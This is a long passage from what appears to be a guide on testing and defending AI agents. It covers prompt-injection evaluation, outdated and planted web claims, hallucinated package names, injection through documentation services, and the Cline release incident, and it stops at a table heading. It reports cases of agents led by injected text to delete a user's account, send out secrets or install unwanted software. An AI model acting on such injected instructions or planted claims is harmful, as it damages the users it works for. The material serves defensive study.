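A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every agent. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how a particular agent responds and revises the attack. Fixed tests take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, so they are useful for checking whether an update has made an agent worse. But their results can greatly understate the danger from an attacker who studies the agent.

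*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's office environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

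The testers developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks weren't just tailored to one task. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. Current models would score differently, but anyone who approved that agent because of the 11% would have badly misjudged it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most.

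Studies from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks can succeed against defences that do well against fixed ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one detector stopped all the fixed attacks on every model tested, but adaptive attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. Adaptive attacks generally did better when a defence relied partly on a language model's judgement, which is another reason to prefer limits enforced by ordinary code. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done best on fixed tests. That paper proposes its own defence, which gave the researchers a reason to look hard for weaknesses in the others. But *MetaPI* (2026), a project to build benchmarks, found no defence that was both useful and secure under adaptive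 attack.

The meaning of a good AgentDojo score depends on the attacks used in the test. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that testers could add adaptive attacks, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it reviewed, including AgentDojo, came only with template attacks that weren't tailored to particular tasks. A buyer should ask which attacks the tester used, what the attackers knew about the defence and how many attempts they had.

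A developer who can't do adaptive testing can still improve a fixed list of attacks by choosing ones that have fooled more resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the public competition with 13 models, these attacks were especially likely to work on weaker models too. Attacks that had fooled only weaker models were much less useful against the more resistant ones.

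A developer can also test limits on an agent's actions without any attack text. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on restricting browser agents, replaces the hijacked agent with a script that performs the attacker's steps directly, such as creating an access token on GitLab. If the restrictions stop the script, they will also stop an agent that tries the same steps, however persuasive the injected instruction. The hotel agent's developer could use such a script to check that the payment software rejects any charge above the card's limit.

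### What MUZZLE and IPI-proxy let a tester measure

MUZZLE automates adaptive testing for web agents. The tester supplies the agent, an ordinary user task and a description of the harm to attempt. MUZZLE then measures how often the agent starts to carry out that harm and how often it finishes. The tests run on copies of websites that reset to the same state each time, so the tester can change one part of the agent and keep everything else the same.

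Syros and colleagues compared two agent programs, Browser Use and Agent-E, both running on GPT-4o and working on a code-sharing site. Browser Use started on the attacker's goal in 11 of 15 runs and finished it in 3, while Agent-E started in 9 and finished in 7. They attribute Agent-E's higher completion count to its planner, which receives only a report of whether each step succeeded and so can't detect that the part operating the browser has begun following the attacker's instructions.

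MUZZLE can also measure harm that spreads from one website to another. In one run, an agent that was supposed to manage issues on the code-sharing site went to a forum instead, logged in with the user's stored password and deleted the user's account there.

On goals suitable for both systems, WASP's fixed texts succeeded in 20% of 30 runs and MUZZLE's adapted texts in 86.7%. The comparison is biased towards MUZZLE because Syros and colleagues chose goals that it had already achieved. Most of their other results come from five runs per goal, which is too few to rank models reliably. More runs would take a moderate amount of time, since a typical successful run lasted about 15 minutes, including over five minutes to prepare and restore the websites.

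*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing company agents that may open only approved sites and therefore can't visit a benchmark's test pages. The tool adds test instructions to real pages on their way to the agent, without changing the websites themselves. The tester can vary the instruction, how it is hidden and where it appears on the page to find out which combinations get through the agent's processing of the page. A separate server logs any data the agent sends to it, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's own records.

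Chen and colleagues don't report success rates for any agent. The tool's 820 test instructions come from six earlier collections, so a good result shows resistance only to known attacks. The server also can't detect an unwanted booking or a deleted file. Because the agent works on live websites, the tester should use test accounts in case an attack succeeds.

An agent with long-term memory also needs to be tested for attacks that carry over from one session to another. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of research up to April 2026 tested for these. A tester could let the agent read a page containing a test instruction in one session, then check for harm during unrelated tasks in later sessions.

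### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with this result is the one that would produce 300 failures in a row 5% of the time:

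(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

An agent that resists all 300 injection attempts in a test may still be one that an attacker with 100 attempts would probably fool. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 1% for 300 attempts. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Showing that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding takes about 30,000.

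Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals and found an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the rate should have reached almost 100%. Some attacks probably work nearly every time, while others rarely work even when repeated.

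Repetition also makes a perfect score less informative. If 300 attempts consist of 30 attacks repeated ten times, and each attack nearly always has the same result, the test provides little more information than 30 attempts would. The upper limit on the true attack success rate is almost 10% rather than 1%. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new attacks and tasks than from further repeats.

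Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. They can also reuse an attack that works. If 1,000 employees use the same agent, an attack that works on one person's copy will probably work on many others, so a company might have no incidents for months and then dozens in a day. The 95% confidence applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker may well invent a different kind.

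The tester should also do these calculations separately for each kind of harm. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and a single average hides that difference. If an agent never sends a passport number in 20 attempts, that is weak evidence that it won't send one later, even if the whole test contains 2,000 attempts.

### Signs of a misleading result

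Four signs should make a buyer doubt a low attack success rate:

- **The tester used only old or weak attacks.** Using an AI model to write new ones doesn't guarantee a strong test. When *MetaPI* used a GPT model as the attacker, only 29% of attacks succeeded, because the model refused to write some of them.
- **The tester counted failures as resistance.** Runs that crash, or in which the page is too long for the model, should appear separately in the results.
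- **The results don't include usefulness.** In WASP, no attack succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent that used OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, but it completed only 30% of the users' tasks under attack. The same model in different software, without that arrangement, completed 75% and let two of 84 attacks succeed.
- **The supplier doesn't state which safeguards were on.** System cards show how much detectors and action checks can change a result, so a score obtained with them doesn't apply to a customer who runs the model without them.

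## Judging whether a page is current and true

An agent that passes every injection test can still repeat outdated information or a false claim that someone published for AI systems to pick up.

### Instructions that used to be right

Outdated information can look right because it was once accurate, as with a manual for an earlier model of boiler, a visa rule that a government has replaced or a software command that its developers have withdrawn. Software offers the clearest examples because developers record their changes. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a function called `torch.gels` in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In August 2019, PyTorch's developers deprecated it (advised people to stop using it) and recommended `torch.lstsq` instead. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` too, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A page from 2020 that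 recommends replacing `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` is therefore also out of date.

Instructions written for agents also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, and some of these files still refer to a folder that no longer contains the code.

Search can favour old pages because it mainly matches text to the query, and an old page often matches as well as its replacement. An old page has also had longer to collect links from other sites, which many search engines use to rank pages higher. The agent can worsen this bias by searching for a name it learned in training, such as that of a withdrawn command, because the search will find pages written when the name was still in use.

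In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search engine returns outdated documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, picked out facts that had changed, and used language models to write questions about them, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their test search engine held both old and new versions of the articles. With ordinary text matching, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Giving newer documents more weight reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

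In one experiment, models received passages directly, each with the date of its last change, and were told to prefer the most current information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. Adding one outdated passage reduced correct answers to 80.8% and raised wrong ones to 14.6%. Models were much more likely to give a confident wrong answer when they received only the outdated passage than when they received nothing useful.

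The order of the passages also mattered, but the best order differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first (88.0% correct, compared with 74.4% with the oldest first), while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newest last (61.7%, compared with 40.8%). These models are old, and the test differed from a real web search. Its outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they resembled the current passages more closely than old web pages usually would. A developer should test the order on the model the agent will use.

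### What a page's date can and can't settle

A page may have several dates. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) looked for them in a page's metadata, in separate fields for publication and modification, and in the visible text, and preferred the publication date when it found more than one. That suits measuring an article's age, but for an agent checking a hotel's cancellation terms, it is more useful to know when the hotel last changed them. Even a recent modification date doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the terms, because correcting a spelling mistake can update it.

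*ForecastGym* (2026) explains that filtering search results by date excludes undated pages, even those that have the answer. The filter can also let through a page that was rewritten but kept its early date, such as a game preview that became a report of the result.

The agent may also be reading an old copy of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI search services about 90 public pages while downloading the same pages directly. Only Anthropic's service reported both when it had fetched each page and what text it had received. For 65% of the pages, it had fetched its copy more than an hour before the question. The study judged 20 pages stale, compared with 3 errors when it added a random tag to the address to force a new download. Customers can't easily make this check with a service that doesn't report fetch times.

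How much an hour or a day matters depends on the subject. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which researchers downloaded the pages behind search results repeatedly over a week. They estimated a half-life for each kind of question, the time after which half the pages have changed. It was 3 hours for fast-changing subjects, 15 hours for medium ones and 16 days for slow ones. If pages change at a steady rate, the chance that a stored copy still matches the live page is

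2^(−age of the copy ÷ half-life)

A day-old copy has about a 33% chance of still matching the live page if the subject changes at a medium pace (2^(−24/15)), and about a 96% chance if it changes slowly (2^(−1/16)). These figures overstate the risk of using an old copy, because any change to a page's main text counted, whether or not it affected the answer. Even pages about timeless questions had a half-life of 22 days. An agent could still use such estimates to decide whether to use a stored copy or download the page again.

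### When a page contradicts the model's training

A model's training data stops at some date, so a newer page may contradict what the model learned. Always trusting one over the other doesn't work, because the page could be an update or a mistake.

Without a page to correct them, models often repeat outdated information from their training. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of Python code that called for either a deprecated function or its replacement. Among the completions that used one of the two, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one, depending on the model. That share was 70% to 90% when the surrounding code came from a program that used the old function, and 9% to 18% when it came from an up-to-date program. An old tutorial in an agent's context might similarly lead the model to use other outdated commands, including ones the tutorial never mentions.

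An agent can find the correct page, accept it and still write something that mixes old and new. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 mostly older models on 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models were trained. Given a short description of the change, the models tried to use the updated function about 75% of the time, but only 43% of those attempts ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Prompting the models to reason first, or to check their code against the documentation afterwards, added about 11 percentage points.

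Models can also give answers that are too new for the user's needs. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 67% of tasks in an old version of the quantum computing library Qiskit and 82% in the newest. For a version in between, it solved only 25%, apparently because it used the newest style even when the prompt named the version.

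Scepticism towards surprising pages isn't a solution, because it also blocks true updates. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models reports that contradicted well-known facts. Some reports were lies and others were legitimate updates. With three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the lies and 41% of the updates. With three identical reports, it accepted 16% of the lies and 11% of the updates. The number and wording of the reports affected how often the model accepted them, but their truth made little consistent difference.

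### Changes the agent never looks for

An agent can't resolve a conflict it never discovers. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an itinerary for Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When asked directly whether the museum was open, the same model searched and found the closure.

To measure this gap, they collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training. For each event they wrote a direct question and a request that depended on the event without mentioning it. One request asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword. Tony Hoare, an obvious candidate, had died in March. They kept only requests for which the model named the person every time with search off. If the model left the person out with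 search on, it had probably learned of the death.

The table shows how often three models were right about deaths when using their own suppliers' search tools. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, low effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
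| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |

Most failures happened because models didn't search. In tests with a shared search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 23% of the indirect requests about deaths, even at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time. Higher effort helped mainly by making models search. The gaps were smaller for people leaving office, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change. A hotel's closure probably resembles a death more than an election, since it happens once and the request contains no hint of it.

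Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a buyer can't confirm this from an ordinary score on time-sensitive questions. Such questions usually tell the agent what to look up, and some test memory instead of search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, with no internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an established test of changing facts, but 20.5% of questions about fresh news.

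### Claims that somebody planted

Researchers studied planted claims before marketers began using them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues inserted passages into the document collection a model searched, to steer its answers to chosen questions. On the open web, an attacker may be able to do this just by publishing a page, without access to anyone's collection.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a false page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that ChatGPT and Google then told people who asked that he was the champion. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that one page can easily dominate the results for this topic because hardly anyone searches for it. A false claim about a famous person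 would have more competition from other pages, but many questions that matter to a buyer are nearly as obscure, such as which firm in a small town repairs a particular machine.

Companies had already found a commercial use for the method. According to PPC Land, marketers had noticed by May 2025 that if a company published an article ranking itself the best in its field, even on its own site, Google's AI Overviews would repeat the claim.

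Microsoft (2026) found a related practice in which companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, including some in health and finance. The prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, so training a model to distrust web pages may not help. If the assistant stores the instruction, the company could have an advantage in answers weeks later.

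Microsoft didn't measure how many of these attempts worked, and the results varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occurred. Copilot now filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. A developer could also require the user's approval before text from a link enters the agent's memory.

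In May 2026, Google changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes this as a clarification of existing rules, under which Google may act against offending sites. The policy could discourage businesses that depend on Google for visitors from such manipulation. It offers less protection to an agent that uses another company's search, and none against a false page that Google hasn't yet identified.

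### One false report among many true records

Germain's page had little competition, but *DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when correct information is also available. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The researchers then added one short trade publication article that named the wrong supplier.

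Adding one such document to each task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of them in every task. But it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, apparently because the false document seemed to answer the question.

The kind of source made some difference. GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer in 84% of the tasks it had previously solved when the claim came from a trade publication, and in 54% when it came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post. An official-looking audit report was no more persuasive than the trade publication.

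This test favours the lie because only the truth has to be pieced together. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks instead of 12, comparing one run of each version. Organisations that want agents to get their rules right should therefore state them plainly on one page.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, also found that a source's apparent authority and style affected whether agents adopted false conclusions. A page's rank in the search results and the addition of more false documents after the first had little effect. When models checked the documents separately, they consistently classified them as misleading, yet research agents could still adopt the documents' conclusions. Similarly, models often flag injections when asked about them but follow them during a task.

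### Five checks, in order

An agent can check a fact that matters to the user's decision in five steps:

1. **Fix the date and version.** The agent should work out which period, place, product or software version the answer must fit. For a hotel booking, the relevant cancellation terms are usually those in force when the user books, which may differ from those at the time of an earlier stay.
2. **Go to the issuing body.** The best source for a visa rule is the government that made it, and for a command the developers who maintain the software. The agent should confirm the official address somewhere other than the page itself, since a fake site can describe itself as official. An issuer is an authority on its own rules but not on its own merits, so a hotel's page can settle its check-in time but not whether it is the quietest in Ghent.
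3. **Look for a replacement.** The agent should search explicitly for whether the rule, product or place has changed, closed or been withdrawn. If it finds a replacement, it should repeat the search for that one, as the PyTorch example shows.
4. **Require independent sources.** When the issuer can't settle the question, the agent needs sources that gathered their information separately. Different website names are not enough.
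5. **Report disagreement.** If good sources still conflict, the answer should give both versions with their dates and explain which one the agent prefers.

The date comes first because even a trustworthy page is useless if it describes the wrong version. Phukan and colleagues warn that the work of checking everything grows quickly, since each rejected recommendation needs a replacement that must also be checked. The agent could reserve the full sequence of checks for facts that are likely to have changed or where an error would have serious consequences.

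### Three pages that copy a fourth

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a hotel in Ghent allows free cancellation the day before arrival. A travel blog, a comparison site and a newspaper's weekend guide all give the limit as 24 hours before arrival. If each page had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

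The agent then compares the pages more closely and finds that all three describe the hotel's 41 rooms and its library of cookery books in the same order and in similar words. The newspaper credits a press release from the hotel's opening in 2023, and the other two give no source. The three pages almost certainly repeat the press release, so they count as one source. If the release has a 20% chance of being wrong today, the chance that all three pages are wrong is also 20%, which is 25 times the first estimate.

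The 2023 press release giving a 24-hour limit did come from the issuing body, but it is three years old, so the agent looks for something newer. The hotel's current booking terms set the limit at 72 hours. The agent should give the traveller that figure and mention that other sites still show 24 hours, apparently from that release. If the agent can't open the booking terms, it should present 24 hours as an unconfirmed figure from 2023 and suggest asking the hotel before paying.

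Independent sources wouldn't have been enough here, because three writers who each phoned the hotel in 2023 would also agree with one another and now be wrong.

Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. This figure is a lower limit because their sample left out many of the matching copies. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

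They also tested whether models count copies as confirmation. They invented people and made false claims about them, so that the models had no knowledge to fall back on. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
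| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as further evidence, even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and the model rejected every claim when told that the reports shared a source. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% with a note that they were rewrites of one story. A strong model may therefore make good use of information about copying if the agent's software supplies it, but be unable to tell from the pages alone that reports were copied.

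Software can find some of the copying. A standard text-similarity test caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues added a test of whether a report contains new names, since a rewrite rarely adds any. With both tests and only one report shown from each group, phi4 accepted 9% of copied lies and 14% of rewritten ones, down from between 57% and 67%. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Neither test helps much against people who agree on a false claim and write it up separately.

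### How well agents check

A general instruction to verify sources helps an agent only a little. In the DRNOISE tests, it raised GPT-5.4's score on tasks with a false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two specific instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote these knowing what kind of false document the agent would face, so a developer without that knowledge would probably gain less. When GPT-5.4 received all the relevant records at once, it solved 91 tasks despite the false document. Its main weakness was in gathering the evidence, though in some runs it gave the false answer even after seeing a clear refutation.

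How often an agent consults the issuing body depends partly on the software around the model. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested coding agents on adapting programs to new versions of other software, with 203 tasks for each combination of model and agent program. In that study, GPT-5.5 consulted documentation, release notes or similar evidence in 97 runs in Codex, but in only 18 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In many of the other runs, the agent inspected the new software's code directly, which can be a better source than its documentation. Looking something up fails if the search index is out of date. In *YUL* (2026), an agent twice consulted a search service that listed outdated releases as the newest.

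Adding agents doesn't add sources if they all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read the same feed and drew a false conclusion from it. Acceptance of that conclusion stayed above 50% both when the agents took a majority vote and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. A second agent is more useful if it looks for the issuing body's current page than if it rereads the first agent's sources.

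Agents often skip these checks, so a developer can build the most important ones into the program that runs the agent. For the hotel, the program could let the agent describe a room as refundable only after fetching the current booking terms from the hotel's own site that day. If the agent can't get them, the program can label the cancellation terms as unconfirmed.

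## Checking software that the agent finds online

A wrong cancellation deadline can cost a traveller a deposit. If an agent installs the wrong software, a stranger's code can run on the traveller's computer.

### Installing a package runs a stranger's code

Suppose the traveller asks a coding agent for a program that tracks room prices in Ghent. The agent will write some of the code itself and use existing packages for the rest, such as one to download web pages and another to read prices from them. It lists these packages in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager downloads them from a registry, a public collection of packages. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages need other packages, so a manifest that lists two can bring in dozens. All this outside code, and the systems that deliver it, make up the program's software supply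 chain.

A package runs with the same access as the program that uses it. Many package managers also let a package run a script during installation, so a malicious package can do damage before the program uses it. Registries offer little protection against this. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

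Human developers take the same risk, but they usually at least read a package's name before installing it. An agent can hit an error, search for it and run the command it finds within a minute, and the user sees only that the program works. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration by security researchers at 0DIN, who gave Claude Code a project with no obviously hostile code in it. The agent hit an error during set-up and ran the suggested fix, which let the researchers' hostile code run on the developer's machine.

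### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent and publish malware under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't need to inject any instruction, because the model supplies the name.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. The overall rate was 19.7%, according to *PackMonitor* (2026), and the samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

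In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and later checked the names against the live registries. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. The commercial models had not improved on the best result from 2024, which was also 3.6%. Today's leading models are newer and may do better.

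Counting mistakes can inflate these rates. A Python program can load a package under a name that differs from its registry name. For example, `import yaml` loads the package registered as PyYAML. Churilov at first counted correct lines like this as invented packages and also used outdated package lists. Correcting both mistakes, and removing names that no registry would accept, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

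All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so a malicious package with one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies. More than half of those names differ by one character from a real package's name, which makes them easy to miss when skimming a list.

Attackers have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of the 25 contained malware. If a model invents 4% of the packages it names, and somebody registers 1.1% of those, then

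0.04 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0004

so about one suggested package in 2,300 would be an invented name that someone has since registered. An attacker would presumably choose names that models repeat often, which would raise the risk, but Churilov found no sign of this. The list of shared names was public by accident for six months, and someone registered only one of them, as an empty package. A more worrying finding is that at least 23 names suggested by the models had already hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

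Churilov tested models without search. Search should help, but the evidence is mixed. *YUL* cites tests by Djire and colleagues (2026) in which giving models retrieved text reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

Looking a name up in the registry is a more direct check, since it shows whether the package exists. However, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes that this catches only names nobody has registered. Once an attacker has published a package under the invented name, the lookup finds that package and the name passes the check. Asking a model to confirm its own suggestion is also unreliable, because it may repeat the mistake.

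### Documentation services that pass on strangers' text

Models often generate deprecated commands, so many developers connect their coding agents to a service that supplies current documentation. A well-known company may run the service, but outsiders write much of its text.

Context7, run by the company Upstash, is one of the most widely used tools for supplying software documentation to AI coding assistants, with more than 8 million downloads from npm. It lets the maintainers of a library add rules to help AI assistants understand the documentation. Researchers at Noma Labs found that Context7 passed these rules to agents without any filtering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it. In the researchers' test, a coding assistant requested documentation,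 then sent files containing secrets to an outsider and deleted files from the developer's machine.

Noma Labs disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash deployed a fix on 23 February. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The US government's vulnerability database lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected (NVD, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*), but Lutra Security's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* (2026) dates that record to 18 August. A company that relied only on official records would have learned of the flaw almost six months after the fix.

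Backslash Security warned about Context7 in August 2025. It argued that the safety of the text Context7 supplies depends on the outside sources, and that a connector can't fully solve this problem. Upstash had begun adding trust scores for sources, but Noma Labs later pointed out that people can manipulate trust scores and popularity rankings.

A test of another service, Context Hub, shows how false documentation can lead an agent to add a fake package to a project. Context Hub collects documents from its users, and LAP's *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great* reports that it also lets agents leave notes on them for other agents. The developer Mickey Shmueli prepared documents that named a fake package and gave them to coding agents. According to daily.dev, Anthropic's Haiku model added the package every time and Sonnet did so 53% of the time, while Opus reliably avoided it. Shmueli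 also develops LAP, a rival service, according to Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*, and so had a reason to look for faults. The result is still plausible, since the false line looked like ordinary documentation.

A developer should therefore trust text from a documentation service no more than text from any other website. The agent can use the text to learn how a command works, but should check any package mentioned in it against the registry and the maintainers' site.

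### The Cline release of 17 February 2026

Cline is a coding assistant that developers download from npm about 90,000 times a week. In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of it. The weakness that made this possible was an AI agent that Cline used to sort bug reports. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), give the sequence (times are US Pacific):

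| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline sets up Claude to read new reports on GitHub, with the ability to run commands |
| 1 January 2026 | The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports that a stranger could exploit this |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm access token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | An outsider uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 |
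| 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* explains that before Khan published the test, someone else found it and used it against Cline itself.

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for, and changed nothing else. The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads in about eight hours by the security company StepSecurity. That is close to normal traffic:

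90,000 ÷ 168 hours × 8 hours ≈ 4,300

Fewer people were probably affected, because automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, and the advisory rates the severity as low. The outsider could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

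Cline had given the agent few official permissions. It could read the code and write to bug reports. But it ran on the same system as the process that publishes new versions, so an attacker who controlled the agent could reach that process too. A project that wants an agent to read strangers' bug reports should run the agent on a system with no connection to the project's release process.

Cline made things worse with two ordinary mistakes. It left Khan's report unaddressed for 39 days. Then it deleted the wrong token and relied on an npm page that showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. A safer check is to try the exposed token and confirm that it fails. Cline has since revoked that token and moved to a publishing method that verifies where each release was built.

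### Genuine packages with known flaws

An agent can also choose a genuine package but pick a version with a known security flaw. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to write Python code for 1,000 programming questions and note the version of each package. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, the model chose at least one version with a publicly recorded flaw. Most of those versions had flaws rated high or critical, and most of the flaws were public before the model's training data ended. A recorded flaw doesn't always endanger a program, because the program may never use the faulty part.

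Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to avoid flawed versions made almost no difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of affected tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the model a list of vetted versions cut the share to 15.0%. Adding technical documentation for those versions barely changed the results.

Retrieval helps when it brings in the right information. *YUL* found a similar pattern in agents that could look things up. Across 60 kinds of task, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. For Java packages, Opus consulted the registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek consulted it in 14 and chose an outdated version in 19. Neither agent chose outdated Python or JavaScript packages, mainly because they used commands that fetch the latest version automatically. Some outdated choices were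 deliberate, to suit older software on the machine.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined changes that agents proposed to real projects on GitHub and found that the changes introduced 924 known flaws and fixed 826. Agents introduced flaws at a higher rate than people did, and those flaws were harder to repair. The repair required a major new version, which can break existing code, in 36.8% of cases for agents and 12.9% for people.

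### Five controls and what each one misses

A developer can combine five controls, starting with the ones that need least attention once they are in place. The table applies each to three of the problems above:

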